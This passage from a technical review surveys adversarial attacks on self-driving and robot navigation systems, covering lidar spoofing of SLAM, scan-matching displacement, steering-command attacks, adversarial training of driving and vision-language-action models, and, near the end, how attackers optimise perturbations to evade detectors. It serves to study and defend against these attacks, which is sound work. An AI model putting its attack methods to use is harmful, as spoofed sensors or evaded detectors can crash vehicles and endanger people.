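| Ten "free", one false "occupied" | −3.20 | 3.9% |
| Ten "free", four false "occupied" | −0.66 | 34% |
| Ten "free", five false "occupied" | +0.19 | 55% |

A planner that avoids cells with an occupancy probability above 50% ignores the first four false readings. An end-to-end policy that reads only the latest scan would have a phantom obstacle in its input from the first false reading.

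Occasional false readings don't build up over time either. If a fraction $q$ of all readings are false, the log-odds change on average by $0.847q - 0.405(1-q)$ per reading, which is negative when $q$ is below about 0.32. A fault in every fourth scan would therefore leave the cell free indefinitely.

This also makes the grid slower to react to real obstacles. If a person steps into the cell, the grid needs five readings to register them. At ten scans per second that takes half a second, in which a robot at 0.4 m/s covers 20 centimetres and a car at 10 m/s covers five metres. After 100 "free" readings, it would take 48 "occupied" ones, or nearly five seconds. Engineers therefore usually cap the log-odds. With a cap at −2, three "occupied" readings switch the cell to occupied, whether they are correct or false.

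Adding up log-odds is also only correct if the errors are independent of each other. Errors from specks of dust nearly are, but a badly mounted scanner or a spoofing laser can produce the same false reading in scan after scan, and the grid counts every repeat as new evidence. Ten false "occupied" readings would raise the cell from −4.05 to +4.42, a 99% probability of an obstacle that isn't there. Clearing it would then take eleven correct "free" readings, so the false obstacle would remain for about a second after the attack ended. In a policy without memory, it would disappear with the next clean scan.

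Stored readings help against a hidden obstacle only if the robot detected it before the attack began. If an attacker hides a parked car from the moment it comes into range, the map contains no earlier readings of the car.

### Matching a scan to the map

The grid also relies on the robot knowing where it is, since a correct reading taken from a wrong position ends up in the wrong cell. Many robots and cars find their position by scan matching, in which a program looks for the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that best line up the latest laser scan with the map. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, write this as

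$$R^*, t^* = \arg\min_{R,t} \sum_i w_i \,\|R p_i + t - q_i\|^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a point in the scan, $q_i$ is the matching point on the map and $w_i$ is the program's confidence in the match. The standard algorithm, Iterative Closest Point (ICP), pairs points that lie close together, solves for $R$ and $t$, and repeats with new pairs.

In a simple case with the correct rotation, fixed pairs and equal weights, the best shift is the average of $q_i - p_i$ over all $N$ points. An attacker who can move each point by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the estimated position by at most $\varepsilon$, by moving every point the full distance in the same direction. Random errors of the same size move it by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 points and $\varepsilon = 1$ metre, the attacker can move the estimate by one metre, while random errors move it by about one centimetre.

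This is the same $\sqrt{N}$ ratio as in a linear steering policy, but the worst case here doesn't grow with the number of inputs because each point has only $1/N$ of the total weight. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee such a limit.

Real scan matching is more fragile, because a displaced point can pair with the wrong part of the map. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024), in *Prepared for the Worst*, measured by how much. They trained a network to move lidar points within a set bound so that ICP's position error became as large as possible, then tested it on about 32 km of recorded driving, including drives in rain and snow. The average position errors were:

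| Bound per point | Unchanged scans | Whole scan shifted one way | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.07 m | 1.16 m | 1.86 m |
| 3 m | 0.07 m | 3.14 m | 4.47 m |
| 5 m | 0.07 m | 5.07 m | 6.48 m |

The learned attack sometimes slightly exceeded its bound, so the team let the simple shift exceed it too, by up to 18 centimetres. At a bound of one metre, the learned attack caused less than twice the error that the simple calculation predicts, but an error of 1.86 metres is still more than enough to put a car in the next lane.

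Moving every point by about a metre is a far larger change than rain or snow usually causes. The test also matched each scan separately, without wheel or motion sensors that could have ruled out a sudden jump, and it left out scans for which ICP found no stable answer. The figures are therefore upper estimates for only one step of a navigation system.

An attacker can also remove points rather than move them. Some matching programs give most of the weight to a few distinctive regions, so losing those regions matters far more than losing the same number of points elsewhere. Lao and colleagues tested this on three neural networks that match scans. In a road test, they covered roadside objects with a material that absorbs the lidar's infrared light. Hiding a single region this way increased the position error of one network, GeoTransformer, from 0.13 to 5.95 metres, although it had been the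 most robust of the three on a standard set of recordings. The team chose a vulnerable pair of scans for the road test and used no GPS, so the result shows how large the error can get but can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

Lao and colleagues note that self-driving platforms don't yet use such networks to find their position. Autoware instead divides the map into cells and fits the scan to the distribution of points in each. When the team digitally removed six regions from its scans at a crossroads, the estimated position was off by 0.28 metres and the heading by 1.8°. At the next match, further on, the errors were 0.5 metres and 2.9°. A car that kept to a heading 2.9° off would drift about half a metre sideways for every ten metres it drove.

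### A false wall that moves

Earlier laser attacks on localisation worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, because on a city street or in a furnished room the correct points usually outweighed the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also works in places with many distinctive shapes. It targets SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds a map while working out its position on it.

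The attack by Nagata and colleagues adds a false wall to the lidar scan. A wall at a fixed distance changes little from one scan to the next, so it causes only small, brief errors. They therefore made the wall move towards and away from the sensor, slowly enough that the program's filter for implausible matches did not reject it. They also shaped the wall so that the false matches all pulled the estimate the same way, which made the errors add up from scan to scan instead of cancelling out.

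An attack counted as successful if it shifted the estimated position by at least three metres. In simulation, with the laser at 100 places along each of three routes, the fixed wall succeeded in 22.8% of cases and the moving wall in 87.2%, averaged over three SLAM programs. In real indoor tests, the moving wall succeeded almost every time against all three programs. However, each set of 100 trials reran the same recorded data with different random seeds, so the results show that the programs fail reliably on those recordings, not that the attack would work in nearly every room.

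Three metres is a demanding threshold, since Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a localisation error of 0.29 metres could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, and 0.74 metres on a highway. But the attacker has to know the route and the lidar's scan pattern, and lidars that randomise their pulses may block the attack. The sensors' output also wasn't used to steer a vehicle, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot would have done with the wrong position.

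### Points added inside the software

Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2025), in *SLACK*, assumed an attacker who has broken into the car's software and can alter each scan before SLAM receives it. They trained a network to add points that resemble moving objects while leaving the rest of the scan nearly unchanged. They then ran Google's Cartographer, a widely used SLAM program, on ten recordings from KITTI, a driving dataset. The position errors along the route for six of them, in metres, were:

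| Recording | No attack | Random noise | SLACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 144.3 | 142.5 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 196.5 | 191.6 | 194.6 |
| 9 | 11.9 | 31.0 | 221.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 48.6 | 109.0 |

In recordings 5, 9 and 10, random noise in the same number of points did much less harm than the attack, which is good evidence that the position of the added points matters. In recording 6, though, noise did as much harm as the attack, so an ordinary fault could also make a robot with this software lose its way. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of points added, so it is unclear how small the change was.

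Kumar and colleagues suggest that loop closure can protect a map. When the car returns to a place it has already mapped, SLAM can recognise the place and correct the error accumulated since the last visit. Recordings 2 and 8 contain several such returns, and the attack made little difference there. Loop closure is a plausible explanation, but both recordings had errors of more than 130 metres without any attack, so there was little accuracy for the attack to reduce. A fair test would need recordings with many returns and a map that is accurate without the attack.

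### Finding a place from a photograph

A robot with a camera can find its position by comparing the current image with a database of photographs taken at known places. To save memory, some systems compress each image into a short code. They turn the image into a list of numbers, split the list into parts and replace each part with the nearest pattern in a stored set. If a part is almost equally close to two patterns, a tiny change to the image can change the code, much as a small change can make a planner switch from one candidate path to another.

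Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, exploited these boundaries with full knowledge of the network, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. On street images from Pittsburgh, one system with 32-bit codes found a photograph taken within 25 metres of the right place in 85.2% of cases. The rate fell to 47.1% under their attack, compared with 59.6% under ordinary projected gradient descent. Using 64-bit codes helped a little, as the rate fell from 87.5% to 54.8%.

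Perturbations inserted into the localisation software of a wheeled robot and a drone made the estimated routes stray further from the GPS measurements than they did without an attack. The attack altered only one of the ten frames the camera delivered each second.

The main benchmark matched each image separately. A navigation system that tracks its own movement could reject a match on the other side of the city, since no robot can travel that far between two frames. An attacker would then have to find a wrong match nearby, which is probably harder. Li and Shang didn't test such a filter or compare their attack with random noise of the same size.

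### Sensors that check the position

Most vehicles carry other sensors that measure movement, such as inertial sensors, which record acceleration and rotation, but these alone don't make a position estimate safe. Two of the three SLAM programs that Nagata and colleagues misled, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine lidar with inertial measurements. Autoware had GPS and inertial data when the missing regions shifted its position by half a metre. GPS didn't prevent the error, but it helped Autoware return to the right path after leaving the affected area.

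When a program combines measurements from different sensors into one estimate, false data from one sensor can outweigh correct data from another, as it can in policies that mix camera and lidar features. An independent check has to keep the measurements separate and compare them.

Nagata and colleagues built such a check. It compares the direction and speed of travel from SLAM with those from dead reckoning, which uses inertial sensors and wheel rotation instead of lidar. If the two differ too much, the robot discards the SLAM result and relies on dead reckoning until the attack ends, then restarts SLAM. In simulation, 96% of the check's alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors. It also prevented the sudden large jumps in position that occurred without it.

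Dead reckoning works only temporarily because its small errors accumulate. A drift of 1% of the distance travelled puts a car off by 0.3 metres after 30 metres, which may already be too much for a narrow lane. A patient attacker could also try to keep the false movement below the alarm threshold. Nagata and colleagues tuned the threshold on one simulated route and tested it on others, and they acknowledge that it is hard to choose good settings for an unfamiliar route.

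Independent checks are therefore valuable, but they don't require a map. In CARLA, GPS rules protected end-to-end agents by overriding the patches.

### A position that engineers can inspect

A map-based system makes such comparisons easier. It estimates its position in metres, so a program can subtract the position from a second earlier and check whether the wheels turned far enough to explain the difference. Many end-to-end policies produce no position estimate. The planner in a map-based system also chooses its path using this estimate, so checking it tests what the decision is based on. A vision-language-action model's written explanation isn't guaranteed to reflect the basis of its decision, as Feng and colleagues showed by changing the path without changing the text.

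Engineers can also look for weak points before the robot drives. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues ran their attack along a whole route, limiting the change to each point to one metre. In most places the position error stayed below 2.2 metres, but in a few it reached three to five metres. The worst places included junctions and stretches of road next to car parks, where there were few landmarks to match. A stretch with trees on both sides was much safer.

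An older method, which calculates the worst error with a formula instead of a trained network, had found very similar danger spots on the same route. The weakness seems to depend mostly on the place rather than the particular attack, so an operator can avoid those spots or add landmarks. This is an advantage over end-to-end policies, where retraining the network can move the weak points, as Corsi and colleagues found for small robots.

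But a wrong position doesn't necessarily look wrong. After Autoware's estimate had shifted by half a metre, an engineer would have seen a car in a slightly different place on the road, which looks normal. In the example's obstacle grid, they would have seen an obstacle with a probability of 99%. Inspection reveals the error only if the engineer has something correct to compare it with, so this claim depends heavily on the claim about independent sensors.

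### Steering back to the path

In two studies, from 2023 and 2025, Rui Tan's group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested how well a feedback controller keeps a car on its planned path when an attacker changes the steering command directly. The attacks did not target the sensors.

In both studies, a car travelling at 16 m/s on a motorway in the CARLA simulator had to overtake six cars travelling at 6 m/s. The modular agent was CARLA's own autopilot, which plans a path from map information and follows it with PID controllers. The end-to-end agent had learned by trial and error to turn images into steering and throttle. A learned attacking policy interfered during overtaking to try to cause a side collision.

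The steering changed gradually. In the 2025 study, the command $a_t$ at each step of 0.1 seconds was

$$a_t = 0.1\,(u_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's own correction, between −1 and 1, and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can move the steering by only 10% of its range in one step. If the agent did nothing, however, a constant push would take it to $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65% of its range, within a second. At this budget the attacker can push as hard as the agent can correct.

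In the earlier study, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues found the modular agent somewhat more resilient than the end-to-end agent. Most attacks succeeded once the average push per step was above about 0.6 for the modular agent and about 0.5 for the end-to-end agent. Successful attacks took 1.14 seconds on average against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. Under weak attacks, the modular agent also stayed closer to its path.

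Wu, Zhou and colleagues credit the PID controller, which corrects every deviation immediately. The end-to-end agent learned from a reward that combined path following, speed and safety, so it may have given up some precision to drive faster. An agent trained with another reward might have produced a different result.

In a later study, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that the modular agent was very robust to weak attacks but highly susceptible to strong ones. The end-to-end agent drove less precisely under weak attacks or none, but withstood strong ones better.

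The third agent tested was a learned policy that received eight numbers instead of images, including the direction to the next waypoint, the car's speed and the controller's error terms. It stayed stable under weak attacks, but its performance dropped sharply once the attack passed a certain strength. Information about the planned path evidently improved its precision but did not make it robust to strong attacks.

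The team then combined the two approaches in a Path Correction System. The modular agent's feedback controller drives as usual, while a detector compares the car's movement with the prediction of a simple motion model. If the two disagree, the detector switches on a correction from a policy trained under attack. This reduced deviation from the path by up to 78%. Since the learned policy is active only when the detector finds a mismatch, it shouldn't make ordinary driving worse.

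These results may not fully apply to sensor errors, because the agents in both studies had correct information about the road throughout. The autopilot had an accurate map and true positions to plan from, and the end-to-end agent received images in which the simulator had labelled every object correctly. Feedback works best under these conditions, because the measured distance from the path stays correct even while someone disturbs the steering.

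If the estimated position is wrong, feedback holds the car on the wrong line, just as it does when a patch shifts the apparent lane. A more precise controller would only follow the error more closely. The steering studies are therefore good evidence that feedback helps when the actuator is disturbed, but they provide hardly any evidence about disturbed sensors.

### Comparisons with the same sensors

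*Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin et al., 2019) bears more directly on sensors, though it changed which sensors the robots had instead of perturbing them. Simulated robots moved through unfamiliar indoor spaces towards a goal whose distance and direction they always knew. The classic system used SLAM, an obstacle map and a path planner, while the learned one turned its inputs directly into movements.

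The score counts the share of goals reached, with less credit for detours. Averaged over three sets of buildings, the results out of 100 were:

| Input | Classic | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distance and direction only | 45.9 | 31.4 |
| Plus colour images | 6.1 | 44.0 |
| Plus colour images and exact depth | 67.9 | 49.1 |
| Plus images, exact depth and exact position | 82.0 | – |

When given exact depth measurements, the classic system was clearly better. It could back out of a dead end and try another route, while the learned robot often got stuck near obstacles, possibly because it had no lasting memory of the building. This supports the claim that a map's stored measurements help.

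Without depth, however, the classic system almost completely failed. SLAM kept losing track of the robot's position and restarting, and the robot did far worse than one that ignored its camera and drove straight towards the goal. The learned robot lost only about five points.

Imperfect depth also lowered the classic system's score a lot. Its average was about 43 when a neural network estimated depth from single images and about 37 when depth came from a stereo camera. The team found that small depth errors degraded both the map and the position estimate, and that larger errors occurred on plain walls and repeating patterns. They didn't give the learned robot the same estimated depth, so even this test doesn't compare the two under identical errors.

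The learned robot had trained on the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience, while some systems of the time trained on years of simulated experience. Its scores therefore don't show what learned navigation can do in 2026. The classic system's failure is more relevant today, because map-based robots still depend on knowing their position.

The road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues have a similar limitation. They corrupted camera images for the end-to-end network but lidar data for the modular system, so the difference in results could come from the sensors as much as from the software.

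Chen and colleagues applied the same laser noise in simulation to their learned local planner, which receives a cost map, and to a classical method called the vector field histogram, which steers towards gaps between obstacles. As the noise increased, the learned planner still reached its goal in most runs, while the classical planner's success rate fell sharply. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical planner relies on the measured clearance around obstacles and often gets stuck where no single step looks like an improvement. Training with noise improved the learned planner further when the test had the same amount of noise.

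Since the classical method also works from a grid of obstacles, this experiment mainly compares two ways of planning on a map. It suggests that using a map doesn't protect a robot if its planner reacts badly to small errors in the map. In a separate test without added noise, the learned planner with a cost map reached its goal in 94% of runs, compared with 85% for a policy that took the laser readings directly. The two had different training algorithms, so the map may not explain the difference.

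A fair comparison would send identical scans to a mapless policy and a map-based system on the same routes and count collisions. It would include both random noise and a persistent false wall, because the obstacle grid handles the noise well and the wall poorly. It would also report how long each system took to react to a real person stepping out, since a robot that is slow to register real obstacles can appear robust to false ones.

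## Training policies to withstand perturbation

Engineers can prepare a policy for bad input by adding ordinary faults, such as blur, to its training images. In adversarial training, they instead search for the perturbations that harm the policy most and train on those. A November 2026 study of large driving models used ordinary faults, while most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from smaller driving networks and robot arms.

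### Blurred and dimmed images

The November study, *GWMDriveVLA*, trained a planner based on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model either on clean images only or on equal shares of clean, blurred and half-brightness images. On NAVSIM, which scores planners from 0 to 100, blur and dimming lowered the planner's score by an average of 2.20 points after clean training but only 0.38 after mixed training. Both versions scored about 86.8 on clean images.

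In one run, training on the mixed images also reduced the average loss under three other faults by 0.61 points, but nearly all of the improvement was on motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. JPEG compression and pixel noise did about as much harm as before.

Part of the gain also disappeared in the next stage of training, when the planner tried out paths and learned from their NAVSIM scores. That stage raised the score on clean images to 91.05, but the number of points lost to blur and dimming grew from 0.38 to 0.84. On blurred images, the planner made more progress but kept a smaller safety margin and caused more collisions. The PPO robot that Wisniewski and colleagues trained with laser noise had also learned to take more risks.

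The team's final model was DriveBase+, with 8 billion parameters. The team adapted its vision-language model to the blurred and dimmed images before training it on scores. DriveBase+ lost 0.31 points under those faults, compared with 1.09 for the best earlier model. Adapting it on clean images alone made it less robust, so the improvement depended on the corrupted images. When the team replaced every image with plain grey, DriveBase+ lost more points than a comparison model, so its robustness didn't come simply from not using the camera images.

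The study did not test adversarial attacks. Bouzidi and colleagues report that DERAIL lowered other planners' scores on the same benchmark by 40% to 80%, so a two-point gain under blur is not evidence of protection against an attacker.

### The minimum-maximum problem

Ordinary training adjusts a policy's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average loss on recorded images $x$ and human paths $\tau$. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss within a perturbation budget:

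$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta), \tau\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it in a loop:

1. Take a batch of images with their recorded paths.
2. Keep the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a harmful perturbation for each image.
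3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, often together with clean ones.
4. Repeat with new images and new perturbations.

The program has to compute new perturbations after each weight update because the old ones were designed for the previous weights. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with five PGD steps per update takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with twenty takes about 21 times as much.

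For a linear steering policy with weights $w_i$ and correct command $y$, the inner problem has an exact answer. If the loss is the absolute error, the attacker can add at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ to it, so the training problem becomes

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|w \cdot x - y| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\,\Big].$$

The second term penalises every weight, so using a pixel lowers the total loss only if the pixel improves the steering more than it helps the attacker.

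This also suggests why performance on clean images can fall. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels can darken the brighter side of an edge and brighten the darker side, erasing any edge with a contrast of up to 16 levels. This is enough to erase a worn lane line that is 12 levels brighter than the road, but not a fresh one that is 100 levels brighter. The training therefore discourages the policy from relying on worn lines, although they mark the lane correctly when there is no attack.

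### Paths and internal stages

A steering command can only be too far left or too far right, but a path can be wrong in many ways. If the loss is the distance from the human driver's path, the inner search of adversarial training maximizes displacement, and the result may be a harmless move into an empty lane. In the DERAIL experiments, attacks that targeted a planner's training loss caused far fewer collisions than attacks that aimed for dangerous driving. A planner trained only against large displacements could remain vulnerable to smaller, more dangerous ones.

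Many planners also have several internal stages. UniAD, for example, has five learned modules, which track road users, map the lanes, predict movements, predict occupied space and plan the path. Each has its own loss, and an error in one can spread to the next.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) presents a method for such planners called MA2T. It adds noise at the input of each module and chooses the noise to increase the weighted sum of all the modules' losses. The planner then learns to reduce the same sum:

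$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k L_k\Big].$$

The noise added to later modules resembles errors that earlier modules might pass on, although an attacker who changes only the camera image couldn't add it directly. MA2T adjusts each module's weight $w_k$ according to how much that module's loss has fallen so far, so that no single module dominates training.

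On nuScenes, MA2T outperformed other training methods by 5% to 10%. It reduced UniAD's average path error under PGD attack from 2.43 to 1.72 metres, but raised its error on clean images from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. It also raised the error of VAD, another planner, on clean images from 0.73 to 1.08 metres.

In a closed-loop test in CARLA, VAD's driving score was 37.7 without an attack and 25.6 under attack. With MA2T, it was 35.4 under attack. The paper's text gives one of these scores as 26.87, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Repeat runs of TransFuser over 36 CARLA routes typically varied by about 5 points, so an improvement of almost 10 is probably more than chance if this test used a similar number of routes.

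### Robot arms with vision-language-action models

Recent adversarial training of vision-language-action models has mostly been for robot arms. A common target is OpenVLA, a public model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrained only its image encoder. Training alternates between improving an adversarial patch for several steps and updating the encoder to resist it. The patch is reset to a random one at regular intervals, which should keep the encoder from adapting to a single pattern. The retrained model's failure rates were 19.1% and 36.0% lower on patches made by two other methods.

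*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) also retrains only the encoder, but aims to keep the model's attention on the objects it must handle rather than the patch. Under strong attacks, this led to markedly fewer failures than plain adversarial fine-tuning.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues studied interference with the sensors themselves, including lasers aimed at the camera, projected images and blur caused by ultrasound. They trained models on clean data, then on a mix of clean data and simulated attacks. The models became more robust and still performed well on clean data.

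These results make encoder training a promising method for driving models, but the success rates don't apply to them, because a car that enters the opposing lane may be unable to recover, whereas a robot arm can often retry after dropping a cup.

### Missing and noisy sensors

*Learning End-to-End Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sensor Dropout, which randomly removes sensors during training so that a policy can't depend on any one of them. An additional loss term keeps the policy's actions from varying too much. In the racing simulator TORCS, the policy lost little performance with noisy inputs and could still drive when some of its sensors failed.

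The earlier braking example shows how this might work. The car braked when $0.6\,c + 0.4\,l > 0.5$, where $c$ and $l$ were the evidence for an obstacle from the camera and the lidar. If the camera fails when a pedestrian is ahead and $l = 0.9$, the sum is 0.36 and the car doesn't brake. To brake when either sensor is missing and the other reads 0.9, the policy needs both weights above $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

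Suppose training raises both weights to 0.6. If an attack reduces $c$ to 0.1, the sum is still 0.60 and the car brakes. But false lidar points on an empty road, with $l = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, also give 0.60, causing a false stop that the old weights would have prevented. Training with missing sensors can therefore make a policy more vulnerable to false data.

In *Robust Navigation with Cross-Modal Fusion and Knowledge Transfer*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) dealt with random noise by training two policies for an indoor robot. A teacher policy learned to navigate with its map correctly aligned. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher while its map was off by up to half a metre and its laser readings by up to 10 centimetres. In noisy tests, the student reached all its goals in 98.1% of episodes, compared with 74.1% for the teacher and 90.6% for a similar policy that had learned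 by trial and error. The student spent 2.0 seconds per episode in collision, compared with 8.4 for the trial-and-error policy.

Zhang, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and transferable end-to-end navigation against disturbances and external attacks*, started from real accidents involving self-driving cars. They simulated disturbances and attacks in the sensor data and used them for adversarial training. In simulation, this training made navigation policies more robust and worked across different models. The team then evaluated the training in the real world with a lightweight network that combines several sensors. Accidents are a good guide to which ordinary faults matter, but an attacker can choose a pattern that no accident has involved.

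### The loss of clean performance

Adversarial training can cost more than it gains. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested two traffic-sign classifiers on signs with shadows cast on them to mislead the networks. This attack wasn't part of the training. The classifiers' accuracy was:

| Classifier | Clean, before training | Clean, after | Shadowed, before | Shadowed, after |
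|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95% | 74% | 56% | 69% |
| ViT-small | 96% | 68% | 23% | 60% |

YOLOv5-cls gained 13 percentage points on shadowed signs but lost 21 on clean ones, so its overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 60% of signs were under attack. For ViT-small, the threshold is about 43%. The same calculation for UniAD's path errors with MA2T gives

$$0.71\,q > 0.20\,(1-q), \qquad q > 0.22,$$

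where $q$ is the share of attacked frames. Few cars will ever face an attack on more than a fifth of their frames.

Even when the average error is low, a few well-timed errors can cause a crash, so a slightly less accurate path on every drive may be acceptable if it prevents one. It is unclear whether the extra 20 centimetres of error would itself cause crashes, because displacement error predicts closed-loop driving poorly.

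MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest using vision-language models instead. After ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs, NVILA-8B classified about 98% of the shadowed signs correctly and Qwen-VL about 83%. Adversarial training changed their accuracy by at most three percentage points. But recognising a shadowed sign is much easier than resisting a perturbation computed to fool the model. The AFM attack, for example, usually succeeded against SimLingo, which is also based on a vision-language model.

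### Protection from other attacks

A policy may learn to resist only the attacks it trained on. One of the first tests of this on steering networks, *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, compared five attacks and four defences on three networks. An attack succeeded if it changed the steering command by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a network called Epoch, the success rates were:

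| Attack | No defence | After training on the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 59.2% | 39.3% |
| Optimised for each image | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| One optimised pattern for all images | 100% | 100% |
| Generated by a network for each image | 100% | 99.8% |
| One generated pattern for all images | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Adversarial training made only repeated FGSM, the weakest attack, clearly less successful. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time across all three networks and every choice of training attack. Overfitting to the trained attack can't explain this, since most of the networks didn't learn to resist even that attack. A more likely reason is that the researchers added a prepared set of perturbed images to the training data instead of computing new ones as the weights changed. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the full minimum-maximum loop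 can achieve.

No defence protected the networks adequately against all five attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first, reduced the success rate of repeated FGSM on Epoch to about 10% and also weakened the attack optimised for each image, but it didn't stop the other three. Monitoring the graphics processor revealed attacks that needed heavy computation in the car but missed patterns prepared in advance. A detector that compares the network's outputs for the original image and a simplified version caught 78% of attacks, with false alarms on 5% of clean images.

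Later methods vary the attack during training. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested robot arms under 17 perturbations of images, instructions, actions and surroundings, and found that defences trained only on images failed against the other kinds. Its method tracks which perturbation does the most harm and trains on that one more often. It also trains against worst-case errors in the actions. The method raised success rates by 12.6 percentage points for the π0 model and 10.4 for OpenVLA.

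For driving policies that learn by trial and error, the attacker can be a second learned policy. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) criticises earlier versions of this approach because their attackers consider only the present moment, although a driving error can take several seconds to cause a crash. It also argues that learning under constant disturbance can bias the driving policy and make training unstable. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* alternates between training the driving policy and the attacker, so the driving policy keeps meeting new attacks instead of adapting to a fixed pattern. However, its experiments cover only a left turn in a traffic simulator.

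### Weak tests

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it is weak. The MA2T tests used only five attack steps, compared with 20 for DERAIL. They included attacks adapted to the defence, which is better than reusing old perturbations, but a five-step search may still miss much worse perturbations. In the 2020 study, adversarial training made five-step repeated FGSM less effective but did little against the search optimised for each image, which took up to 100 steps.

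A fair test has to compute a new attack against the retrained model. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* did this by re-optimising its strongest patch after training. None of these studies tested an adversarially trained driving planner against DERAIL, so it remains unknown how many of the collisions such training would prevent.

### Computing cost

One pass through the training data with MA2T took about a day for UniAD, and driving models with billions of parameters are far larger. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because it takes so much computation and worsens performance on clean inputs. They instead correct the model's written instructions while it runs.

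Retraining only the image encoder takes less compute, especially if the search for patches needs just the encoders. Training a small set of added parameters, as in DriveBase+, would save less in adversarial training. Fewer weights would be updated, but each step of the inner search would still have to compute gradients through the network.

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid repeating adversarial training for every task. They adversarially train a robot model on a few tasks and record how its weights change. They then average these changes and add the result to the image encoder of a model for another task, which needs no adversarial training of its own. When the changes point in different directions, their average is shorter than the changes typically are. Two perpendicular changes of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. The method therefore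 keeps the direction of the average but sets its length according to the lengths of the original changes.

This method worked better than plain averaging on three kinds of model, though not against every attack. On a real robot arm facing printed patches, it raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

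## Detecting bad input and overriding the policy

Other defences leave the policy as it is and add software that intervenes while the vehicle is driving. This software has to detect bad input, select other information to rely on, and carry out a safe manoeuvre in time. Each of these steps can fail on its own, and many published defences cover only detection.

### Overlapping cameras and consecutive frames

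Sahu and colleagues attacked TransFuser and InterFuser with blur, ghost objects and coloured strips, and built a detector for these attacks called AD². Images from the left, centre and right cameras should match where their views overlap. Consecutive frames should also match closely, because a car at 10 m/s moves only half a metre in the twentieth of a second between them.

The detector takes the current and previous images from all three cameras and compresses each image into 64 numbers. One attention layer compares the cameras and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the input as clean or as one of the three attacks. The network has 1.1 million parameters, takes 0.16 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card and works without access to the driving policy's internals. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. The best competing detector reached 98.1%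 with about twenty times as many parameters.

AD²'s perfect score comes from a narrow test. The training images came from one route and the test images from another, and both sets contained the same three attacks. In a separate analysis, a method that had learned only from clean images partly separated blurred images from clean ones, but not images with ghost objects or coloured strips. AD² had labelled examples of all three attacks, so it might miss a fourth kind. The score also doesn't establish that the network compares frames. Some samples had the same attack in both frames, so the network may have just learned what each attack looks like.

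*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) trained a detector on ordinary images from CARLA, without examples of attacks, then tested it on 105 drives over painted lines meant to mislead an end-to-end policy. It detected the attack in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69, so an emergency stop would have prevented no crash in the other 36.

### Attackers who target the detector

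Neither detector faced an attacker who was trying to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much this matters in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where they defeated all ten of the image-classifier detectors they examined. They considered attackers who were unaware of the detector, who knew its design but not its trained weights, or who knew everything about it.

Two of these detectors were networks trained to recognise perturbed images of handwritten digits. They caught about 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about the detectors. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade them, every attack succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger on average.

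They did this by combining the classifier and the detector into one function and searching for an image that fooled both. Against a driving policy $\pi$, an attacker could similarly look for

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\pi(x+\delta)) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta),$$

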